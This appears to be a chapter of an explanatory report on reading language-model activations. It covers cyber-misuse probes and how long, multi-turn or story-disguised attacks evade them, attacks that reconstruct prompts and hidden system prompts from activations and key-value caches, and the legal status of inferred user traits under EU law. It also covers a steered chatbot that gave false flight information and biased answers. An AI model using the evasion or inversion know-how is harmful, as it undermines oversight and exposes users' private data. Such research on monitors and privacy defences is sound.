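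Long inputs cause a different kind of failure. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 5, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, and the probe flags the attack. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is −0.99, and the probe misses it.

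Keeping only the highest score avoids this, but then one misleading token among hundreds of thousands is enough to cause a false alarm. The moving-window probe mentioned earlier is a compromise that uses windows of ten tokens and gives more weight to the relevant ones. In the table, the long prompts contain up to a million tokens, mostly computer code. The attacks disguised as stories came from another language model that tried to evade detection.

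| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe with learned weights for each token | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Same training, highest scores only | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
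| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The windowed probe handled long prompts, but it missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and over 40% of the disguised ones. Passing the 8% of prompts for which the probe's output was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on every prompt. These error rates have large uncertainties, so the ranking is tentative. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

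A probe can also stop working properly when developers update the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed while the models received ordinary updates. AUROC changed little, but the false-alarm rate often changed. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Resetting the threshold on known harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 4% of its target.

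When an AI agent works through a long task, even a low rate of false alarms per passage can affect many harmless sessions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested probes on 6,282 agent sessions, averaging about 19 scored passages each. If each passage had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 17% of harmless sessions of that length would have at least one, and a single alarm can interrupt the work. The researchers therefore set their threshold by the share of whole sessions that trigger a false alarm.

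## Can the prompt itself be recovered from activations?

A company that wants to run new probes on old conversations could delete the text and keep only the activations. This protects users only if nobody can turn the activations back into text. For several open models, researchers can now recover the text almost perfectly if they have the model's weights and the activation at every token, but they recover less when they have less access.

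### Can two prompts share an activation?

If two prompts produced the same activations, nobody could tell from them which prompt the user had written. A map is injective, or one-to-one, if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Some parts of a transformer aren't injective. For example, the rescaling step before each block gives almost the same output for a vector and for its double.

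Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the network as a whole is nevertheless injective on prompts, with probability one. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in nearly all chatbots. Let r(s; θ) be the final vector at the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ. Then for any two prompts,

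s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It also assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and that training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Finally, every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. This condition allows exponentials and most modern activation functions but rules out functions with sharp corners.

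The proof looks at the squared distance between the two prompts' vectors as a function of the weights:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when D is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. Suppose a network has a single weight θ and outputs θ² for one prompt and 3θ − 2 for the other. The outputs are equal only if θ is exactly 1 or 2, and a weight drawn from a normal distribution has probability zero of being either.

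To show that D isn't zero everywhere, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can reshape a region of possible weights but can't shrink it to zero volume.

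Pimentel and colleagues showed that BERT's activations hold as much information as the text, but they had to assume that no two contexts share a vector. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the corresponding assumption holds for decoder-only models.

### Rounding, and the difference between present and readable

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. An activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits per entry it holds 65,536 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. At around 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must produce the same activation. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, though, so this may never happen with real messages.

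Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of real texts in each of several models and found no collisions. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They also took ten prompts with very similar vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Rounding the models' weights to 4 or 8 bits produced none either, although rounding the stored activations would have been a more direct test.

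Even if different prompts always produce different activations, a prompt may be very hard to recover, just as an encrypted message is hard to read without the key. For this reason, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find an inversion method in practice.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information can't explain a probe's failure. In Dokme and Heck's booking conversations, probes at the last token usually failed to identify a detail from three turns earlier. According to the theorem, that token's vector still identifies the whole conversation. But a detail that a linear probe can't extract from that vector may also be hard for the model to use from it.

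### Rebuilding a prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the exact prompt from the activation vectors at every position in one layer. Later tokens don't affect earlier vectors, so the first vector depends only on the first token. Someone with the model's weights can therefore run candidate tokens through the model until one produces a matching vector. They can then find the second token in the same way, and so on to the end of the prompt.

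Recovering a prompt of T tokens one token at a time takes at most T × V attempts, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Trying every complete prompt would take V to the power T. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is at most a million attempts instead of about 10⁹⁴.

SipIt recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, in about 28 seconds each. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SipIt also recovered every 10-token prompt from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits.

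SipIt still finds the right token when the activations contain small errors, as long as the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. For example, if every wrong candidate is at least 0.6 from the right one and the error is 0.2, the recorded vector is 0.2 from the right candidate and at least 0.4 from all the others.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues had published a similar method some months earlier, without the theorem, in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). They accepted near matches because the same model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware. They used a language model to predict likely next words, which cut the search to about 100 candidates per token. On 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, they recovered every text perfectly from all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B, and at least 99.7%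 of the texts from each of the same layers in Llama 3.1 8B. The rare errors mostly involved odd formatting or accidentally repeated words.

Someone who recovers a prompt this way can check it without the original text by running it through the model and comparing the resulting activations with the ones it was recovered from. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), the accumulated mismatch was about ten billion times larger for wrong reconstructions from GPT-2 than for correct ones.

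Słowikowski and Majewski's own method was slower than SipIt and recovered between 67% and 97.5% of 10-token prompts, depending on how widely it searched. It mostly failed on common function words and recovered content words almost perfectly, so it would tend to recover the words most likely to be sensitive, such as names and illnesses.

All three methods need the model's weights and the vectors at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. Many of the probes in earlier sections use only that vector, so recovering exact text from activations saved for them would be harder. Those activations could still reveal a lot. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a model trained on 2.68 million prompt-activation pairs to reconstruct a prompt's meaning, but not its exact wording, from a single vector of Llama 3.2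 1B.

### Does depth hide the text?

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether deeper layers reveal less of a prompt's wording, as one might expect because they contain more abstract information. The tests used Llama 2 7B and 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. The methods use the model's weights to adjust a guess at the whole prompt until its activations resemble the recorded ones. The token score is the F1 score for the recovered tokens.

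| Layer (of 32) | Prompts recovered exactly | Token score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 88 |
| 8 | 48% | 83 |
| 16 | 32% | 69 |
| 24 | 27% | 75 |
| 32 | 4% | 56 |

Exact recovery becomes much rarer at deeper layers, but the method seems to be the main cause. Thomas and colleagues searched one token at a time and recovered 99.7% of prompts from layer 26 of a model with the same number of layers. Dong and colleagues adjusted all the tokens together, and the signal that guides the adjustment becomes unstable when it passes back through many layers.

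Their approach also works on long prompts. It recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with a token score of 87. In a shorter example, a user describes a quarrel with an ex-boyfriend about picking up the children. The reconstruction contains stray symbols and some wrong words, but nearly the whole story is readable.

### Learning to invert

An attacker without the weights can train a model to translate activations into text. Researchers first did this with text embeddings, single vectors that search systems use to represent whole passages. Słowikowski and Majewski describe a 2023 method by Morris and colleagues that starts with a guess at the text and repeatedly corrects it to bring its embedding closer to the target.

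Dong and colleagues applied the idea to the middle layers of chat models. Their attacker can run texts through the model, record the activations, and train an inverter on the resulting pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the inverter exactly recovered 61% of short prompts from the same collection as its training data, but only 13% of prompts from a different collection with longer prompts.

How well a prompt can be recovered also depends on its subject. An inverter built for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and trained on general requests had a token score of 91 on long messages about mental health but only 60 on programming problems. It sometimes leaves out whole sentences, and these mistakes are harder to notice because the text it writes is still fluent.

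### Adding noise or shuffling the numbers

Dong and colleagues tested several ways of protecting activations from the trained inverter. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits hardly affected the reconstructions. Adding a lot of noise to the input embeddings stopped the attack, but it also reduced the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to chance. With less noise, the score still dropped below 40%, and the reconstructions were almost as good as without noise.

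They also set random entries of the activations to zero. With at least 70% of entries removed, the model performed close to chance, yet the reconstructions still scored over 70 out of 100 for similarity to the original text. That score may mean that little more than the topic survived, because elsewhere in the paper an attack that recovered no correct tokens scored 44 for similarity, and some attacks with token scores below 20 scored over 60.

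Bell (*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, 2026) searched more systematically for a useful level of noise. None of 1,536 ways of adding random noise gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. The attacker only had to pick the right text from a large set of candidates, which is easier than writing it from scratch, so some of these settings might still protect a message that nobody could guess. One kind of noise reduced an inverter's exact recovery of GPT-2 texts from 94% to zero, but it also failed to combine moderate privacy with moderate usefulness. Bell got a better balance by training a model with a different architecture, but that model was somewhat worse at predicting text.

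Other schemes let an outside server run part of a model on activations whose numbers have been shuffled. Shuffling leaves the numbers themselves unchanged, and Thomas and colleagues extended their matching method to recover prompts almost perfectly from three kinds of shuffling, even though the schemes' designers had argued that there were far too many possible orders to search. In *Hidden No More* (2025), the same researchers propose Cascade, which divides a prompt's tokens among several servers, and report that it resists their own attack and earlier ones.

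### The key–value cache

While a chatbot writes a reply, the system stores the keys and values that attention has computed for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key–value cache can take up gigabytes, and providers often move it between machines or keep it for later turns. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cache is almost always unencrypted.

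Researchers tried to recover 1,000 real user prompts from the caches of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Reversing a layer's arithmetic worked almost perfectly in the first layer of two models but failed in deeper layers. Matching candidate tokens one at a time worked in any layer. After the researchers calibrated the matching threshold on known inputs, word overlap with the original prompts was at least 0.97 out of 1 for all five models whose exact weights they had.

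Recovering the prompt depends heavily on having the right weights. When Luo and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B using the original model's weights, the overlap was 0.87 in the first layer and 0.12 in the middle one. Using the weights of the first LLaMA 7B to attack Llama 2 7B recovered almost nothing. An attacker can also load the whole cache into the model and instruct it to repeat the earlier text. The average overlap with this method was 0.42, enough to reveal what many of the prompts were about.

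As a defence, they propose KV-Cloak, which disguises each block of cached vectors in a way that the system can undo. In its basic form,

K′ = S P (K + A) M

where K has one row per token, S and M are secret matrices, P shuffles the rows differently for each block, and A is a secret mask that lets the system work out the shuffle. The model doesn't need the original order, because each key already encodes its token's position.

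KV-Cloak reduced all the reconstructions to the level of random text without lowering the models' test scores. Adding noise was much less effective. On Llama 3.2 1B, noise cut the reading-comprehension score from 46% to 26%, but the calibrated attack still recovered nearly everything.

Luo and colleagues also found KV-Cloak about 200 times faster than standard AES encryption. But they measured AES at only a third of a gigabyte per second, and processors with built-in encryption instructions run it much faster, so AES may be more practical than it appears from this comparison. They tested KV-Cloak only against their own attacks, and anyone who obtains its secret matrices can undo it.

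Some newer models carry a compressed running state between turns. Unlike a cache, this state has no separate entry for each token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) studies what an observer can learn from partial, noisy views of this state after a private turn.

### Reading hidden instructions

A chatbot's prompt often begins with text the user never sees, such as the operator's instructions or stored notes about the user. Anyone with the weights and the activations at every position could recover the whole prompt, including this text. If they have only the activations on the user's message, they can't use token-by-token matching, because it requires knowing the text that came before.

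Pan and colleagues tested whether their LatentQA decoder could identify a hidden system prompt from activations on the user's message alone. It was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, which was given the text of both the message and the chatbot's reply. The activations already contained traces of the system prompt, while GPT-4 had to infer the prompt from its effect on the reply.

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the hidden instructions are part of the prompt. But identifying an instruction is easier than recovering its wording. An instruction to talk like a pirate affects almost any reply, whereas a rule about refunds may have little effect on the reply to a question about opening hours.

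Stored facts about the user also leave traces in the activations on later messages, which is how Choi and colleagues' decoders could work from the user's question alone. Deleting the stored notes from a log therefore doesn't remove all the information in them if those activations remain.

### Who holds the text

Some systems run the first layers of a model on the user's device and send the activations to a server for the rest. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) notes that some developers of such systems acknowledge a privacy risk but have not established how much of the prompt could leak. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) reports that the model's replies can leak too.

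A company might share activations with an outside auditor so that the auditor can run safety probes without reading conversations. But if the model is open and the auditor has activations at every token, the auditor could reconstruct the conversations. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should be subject to the same data-protection rules as prompts.

That is a sensible default for full sets of activations and for key–value caches. A single vector may reveal only the gist of the prompt. An outsider without a closed model's weights has to train an inverter, but the model's provider already has the weights. If the company needs only the result of a probe, it can store that number and delete the activation. Nobody can rebuild a conversation from, for example, a 0.94 probability that the user is male, although that number is still a guess about the user.

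## What are the risks of reading users this way, and what is it good for?

A company that runs a chatbot already has its users' messages, and a careful enough reader could work out from them anything a probe reveals. But a probe needs very little computation. Reading one attribute from Llama-2-Chat-13B with a linear probe takes 5,120 multiplications, while the model performs about 13 billion for every token it processes, or 2.5 million times as many. A company could estimate a hundred attributes of every user after every message at little extra expense.

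Such profiling is also hard to detect from outside. The chatbot doesn't ask the user anything, and the probe adds nothing to the conversation, so an auditor who checks only prompts and replies won't detect it.

*Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) quotes an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in which a car dealer's AI assistant chats with a buyer and gets a good idea of how much the buyer is ready to spend. Human salespeople do this too, but a probe could turn that impression into a number for the dealer's pricing software. Even without a probe, the assistant's assumption could affect the offer. Chen and colleagues' TalkTuner project page reports that steering Llama-2-Chat towards "upper class" made it recommend more expensive cars and New York apartments.

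A contractor that runs some of a model's layers, or stores its key–value cache, may receive activations without any text. The risk is greater here because the contractor can learn things that nobody meant to share with it. If it has an open model's weights and the activation at every token, it could recover the whole prompt. Even a single vector could be enough for it to apply a probe for the user's age or religion, without reconstructing any text. If the model is open, the contractor can train that probe itself on invented users.

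Users can see their own words but not the model's activations or what a company reads from them, so they can't correct a reading that is wrong.

### Wrong readings

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users are minors, and a probe correctly classifies 95% of minors and 95% of adults. Of 10,000 users, 500 are minors and 9,500 are adults. The probe flags 475 of the minors and, by mistake, 475 of the adults, so half the people it flags are adults.

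A company that worries more about failing to flag minors can lower the threshold. If the probe then flags 99% of minors and 15% of adults, it flags 495 minors and 1,425 adults. It misses 5 minors instead of 25, but 74% of the people it flags are adults.

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. In the first example, the 5% false-alarm rate could be 23% for the tenth of adults who write in short, simple sentences and 3% for the rest. That tenth would account for 46% of the false alarms. Someone who writes in a second language could face the higher rate on every service that uses a similar probe.

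The same applies to a probe that reads "male" by default. It is right about every man who asks a neutral question, but it misreads every woman who does until she reveals her gender. In Chen and colleagues' small test with volunteers, the readings were less accurate for women than for men, and one woman said she was "a little offended" at not being understood. But the chatbot also took a male volunteer for a woman and suggested dresses.

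The harm also depends on how the reading is used. A wrong guess about gender may lead to a useless clothing tip, while a wrong guess about age can lock a user out of the service.

### What companies say about age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists account age, typical times of use, usage patterns and the user's stated age among the signals. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as of late November 2026, adds the general topics a user talks about. Neither description mentions activations, but neither rules them out, because the topics could come from a classifier that reads the text or from a probe that reads activations.

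If the system predicts that an account holder is under 18, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts content such as graphic violence and romantic role-play. OpenAI launched this version on August 19, as Koh reports in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors* (2026). The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. When the company isn't confident about someone's age, it chooses the more restricted version, which amounts to lowering the threshold in the example above.

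ChatGPT's age-detection system misclassifies both minors and adults. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that it had classified about 12% of minors as adults. That would be 12 million people, based on the 100 million under-age weekly users mentioned in the same report. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed under the teenage restrictions, but its summary of the problem gives no error rate. Without that rate and the share of users who are minors, nobody outside the company can calculate how many of the flagged accounts belong to adults.

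Adults can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Still, an adult whom the system misclassifies has to give up more personal information than one it classifies correctly. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. Users can also see their current age category in their account settings and object by e-mail to the use of their data for age prediction.

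Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude. Its *Age assurance on Claude* says that the company disables accounts when it detects signals that the user may be under 18, and that users can regain access by verifying their age through an outside company, Yoti. It doesn't specify the signals. The Verge Today carried a report that Anthropic was developing a system to detect "subtle conversational signs" that a user is underage. A probe could detect such signs, but so could a model reading the transcript.

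Neither company publicly says that it reads users' ages from activations. The technique is practical enough, since Google already uses activation probes in Gemini to detect misuse. But a probe would miss signals that aren't in the prompt, such as account age and time of day, so an age system would have good reason to use those signals with or without activations.

### Are inferred traits sensitive data?

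The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from processing some kinds of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* quotes the list in Article 9, which includes data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Of the attributes that researchers have probed most often, only race is clearly on the list. Age, gender, education and income are not on it, although they are still personal data.

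In *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU decided whether the special protection extends to inferred traits. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. One head refused to file and went to court. The declarations named each person's partner, so readers could deduce that person's sexual orientation.

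The Court ruled that this was enough. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports that Article 9 covers personal data that are "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" about someone. Pinsent Masons adds that the deduction can require an "intellectual processing operation" such as comparison. A probe that labels a user as Black, Muslim or depressed makes this kind of deduction, so its output very probably counts as sensitive data. In its 2023 ruling on Meta, the Court held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

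It is less clear whether the activations count when nobody runs a probe on them. Taken literally, "liable indirectly to reveal" would cover almost any conversation that contains a surname, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes could read a racial association from surnames almost perfectly. It would also cover a list of surnames in a company's address book. The Court's cases concerned published declarations, web tracking and pharmacy orders, not a language model's internal state.

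Under the Meta ruling, the prohibition also covers a whole set of data if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection. This could apply to activations, because a user's religion and the format of their question are encoded in the same entries, and researchers who delete one direction for a property can often find the property again along another. A company could reply that it collects messages, in which the items are separate, and only computes the activations from them.

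That passage appears in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. The opinion addresses a different question, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The EDPB concludes that it isn't always, because training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that regulators have to decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must leave only an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data by querying it, with any means reasonably likely to be used.

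The opinion therefore concerns people in the training data more than users, and it does not analyze sensitive data or profiling. But its argument about what counts as personal data also applies to activations. The EDPB says that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, and that data extracted from a model can be personal even if statistical inference has made them inaccurate. This argument fits activations better than weights, because an activation comes from one conversation rather than from the data of millions of people.

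For traits outside Article 9, a company might rely on its "legitimate interest" in profiling. Under the EDPB's three-step test, the company must have a lawful and specific interest, there must be no less intrusive way to pursue it, and the user's interests and rights must not outweigh it. A clothing shop would have trouble with the second step, because its chatbot could ask which sizes the user wants. The third step takes into account what users can reasonably expect, and many probably don't expect a chatbot to form a picture of them. Eight of Chen and colleagues' 19 volunteers were surprised that the chatbot had such a picture or that it was so accurate.

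### A contractor with activations and no names

A contractor might argue that activations without a name attached aren't personal data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that data can still be personal after a company replaces names with codes, but only in certain circumstances, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Two months later, the European Commission proposed a reform that would have helped such a contractor. Under the proposal, data would not be personal for a holder without reasonable means of identifying the person, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*.

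The EU's member states have rejected that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for replacing names with codes. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the GDPR's current wording applies for now.

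Even under the Commission's test, a contractor couldn't assume that activations are anonymous. If the contractor can rebuild a message in which the user gives a name and an employer, it has the means to identify that user. A contractor with only one vector per conversation and no access to the model's weights would have a better case for treating the data as anonymous.

The Commission also considered changing how the GDPR treats sensitive data, but it dropped that amendment before publishing the proposal, as Newman reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (2025). The ruling on inferred traits therefore still stands.

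### Reading moods under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI systems for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data, such as facial images, come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer emotions from such data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

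The words of a typed message aren't biometric data. In guidelines published the same month, the Commission says that the ban covers analyzing how someone types to infer emotion, but not analyzing the text they write. A probe that reads an employee's mood from a typed conversation would therefore fall outside the ban, however accurate it was. If the employee spoke to a model that processes sound directly, the activations would depend on tone of voice, so the same kind of probe would probably be illegal at work.

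The distinction makes sense for cameras and microphones, which can record people without their knowledge, but less sense for chatbots, whose users may describe their feelings in far more detail than their faces would show. The GDPR fills part of the gap, because a reading that a user is depressed is probably health data, though a reading that a user is annoyed probably isn't.

The Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act did not change the definition of emotion recognition. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, the amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. The Act classifies the emotion recognition systems it permits as high-risk, so their developers have more time to comply.

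### Finding bias that the answers hide

The same probes can help people who want a chatbot to treat its users fairly. In a standard test for bias, researchers state the user's gender and check the answer. GPT-5 would do well on such a test for career advice by declining to answer, but it followed stereotypes when given only the user's sport. With an open model, a researcher could find which hobbies, names and turns of phrase change the probe's gender reading most, then test whether those cues change the advice. This would be much faster than trying every cue on every kind of question.

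Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that stored notes about users make such tests more urgent. ChatGPT had the first names of 15% of its users in memory by June 2024, and since 2025 it has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations. If a user's name is in every prompt, the same assumption about gender can affect every answer, and users will find this hard to notice because they never see the answers someone with a different name would get.

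Researchers can test for this kind of bias without inferring anything about real people. They can write the messages themselves, as in most experiments so far, and change only the name. Real conversations would make the results more convincing, but researchers studying racial bias would then need to know or guess people's race, which is sensitive data. The AI Act originally let developers process such data to correct bias, but only in high-risk systems. Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection* describes a proposal to extend this to all AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists permission to process sensitive data as part of the May 2026 deal that led to the amendment.

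Probes could also guard against unwanted personalisation. When a user asks what salary to request, the system could write one answer with the gender direction pushed towards "man" and another with it pushed towards "woman", and withhold the figure if the two differ. This check would double the compute needed for the answer, and it would also need a random push of the same size as a control.

Removing the attribute from the activations would take fewer resources. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that steering could counteract stereotypes, but say it is an open question whether this would work without making the model less capable. They note that when earlier researchers removed gender from word vectors, the bias persisted in subtler forms. In the experiments on film recommendations, exact removal reduced the bias slightly at best.

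A guardrail must also preserve useful personalisation. A woman under 50 usually needs more iron than a man, and a pregnant user who asks about wine needs an answer that takes the pregnancy into account. Gender should not affect a salary figure, but it may be essential to medical advice, so a rule to ignore it everywhere would make some answers worse.

### A dashboard for users

A company could also show users what its chatbot assumes about them. The idea for one such tool came from a 2023 conversation in which, as Weaver recounts, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it switched to addressing her as a woman.

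Viégas, Chen and other colleagues built TalkTuner, a prototype that places a panel beside an ordinary chat with Llama-2-Chat-13B. The panel shows the probes' readings of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage, and updates them after every message. At the start of a conversation, all four are "unknown". Users can also pin an attribute, for example by setting "male" to 100%, and have the chatbot answer again. The system then steers the activations in ten of the model's layers while the model writes.

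Before the user study, the researchers tested this control on 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they steered the model towards opposite values of the attribute and asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the two kinds of user. GPT-4 was right on 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared with 50% for guessing. The changes weren't always harmless. For example, when socioeconomic status was set to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

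The 19 volunteers asked the chatbot for help with an outfit for a birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, the panel without controls for another and the panel with controls for the third. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, asked the volunteers to think aloud, gave them questionnaires and interviewed them.

Most volunteers liked the dashboard. On average, they rated their desire to see the readings at 6.1 out of 7 and their desire for the controls at 6.0. Eleven found the dashboard enjoyable, and seven said it made the chatbot more transparent. Five preferred the controls to writing a better prompt because they didn't have to describe themselves repeatedly.

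Nearly half of the volunteers found biased answers by changing the settings. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three noticed longer or more detailed answers when they set gender to male. A woman who got better answers that way said it made her sad that the best settings "didn't actually match my profile".

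These discoveries are worth following up, but each volunteer compared only a few answers. The dashboard had no option to steer the model in a random direction for comparison, so some of the differences may have come from the steering itself rather than from the model's assumptions about women or poorer people. The shorter itinerary is odd enough to be worth testing on a hundred requests.

Seven volunteers also worried about their privacy, and some of them mentioned targeted advertising. Five called the chatbot's guesses about them uncomfortable. One pointed out that a poor user might dislike having to set the slider to "low". But the discomfort didn't necessarily make people want the readings hidden. One volunteer said that if the chatbot was going to have a picture of her anyway, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

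Ten volunteers linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it read them. That could mislead them, because a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly may still give bad advice about exercise. The confidence percentages may have added to the problem, because they come from probes trained on role-played users with obvious cues and are probably too high for real people.

The sample limits what the study can show about the public. Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, most had a background in science or technology, and all had used chatbots before. They also used the dashboard for only one session, while it was new to them. People who used it every day might stop looking at it or become more careful about what they write.

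A reading can explain a chatbot's response even when it is wrong about the user. The panel wrongly labelled the man who received dress suggestions as female, but the label correctly explained the suggestions. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases. A dashboard should therefore present its readings as the chatbot's assumptions rather than as facts about the person, and its designers should train the probes on what the model assumes. The man also didn't want the chatbot to ignore gender, and would have been happy with stereotypical advice for men.

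At a 2025 workshop on the project, some participants called for companies to give users access to the traits their systems infer. Others worried that the probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, that a simple panel hides how complicated the model is, and that people could misuse the dashboards. For example, a child could set the age to "adult". A company that uses an age reading to protect minors could let users see it, but would need other evidence before letting them change it.
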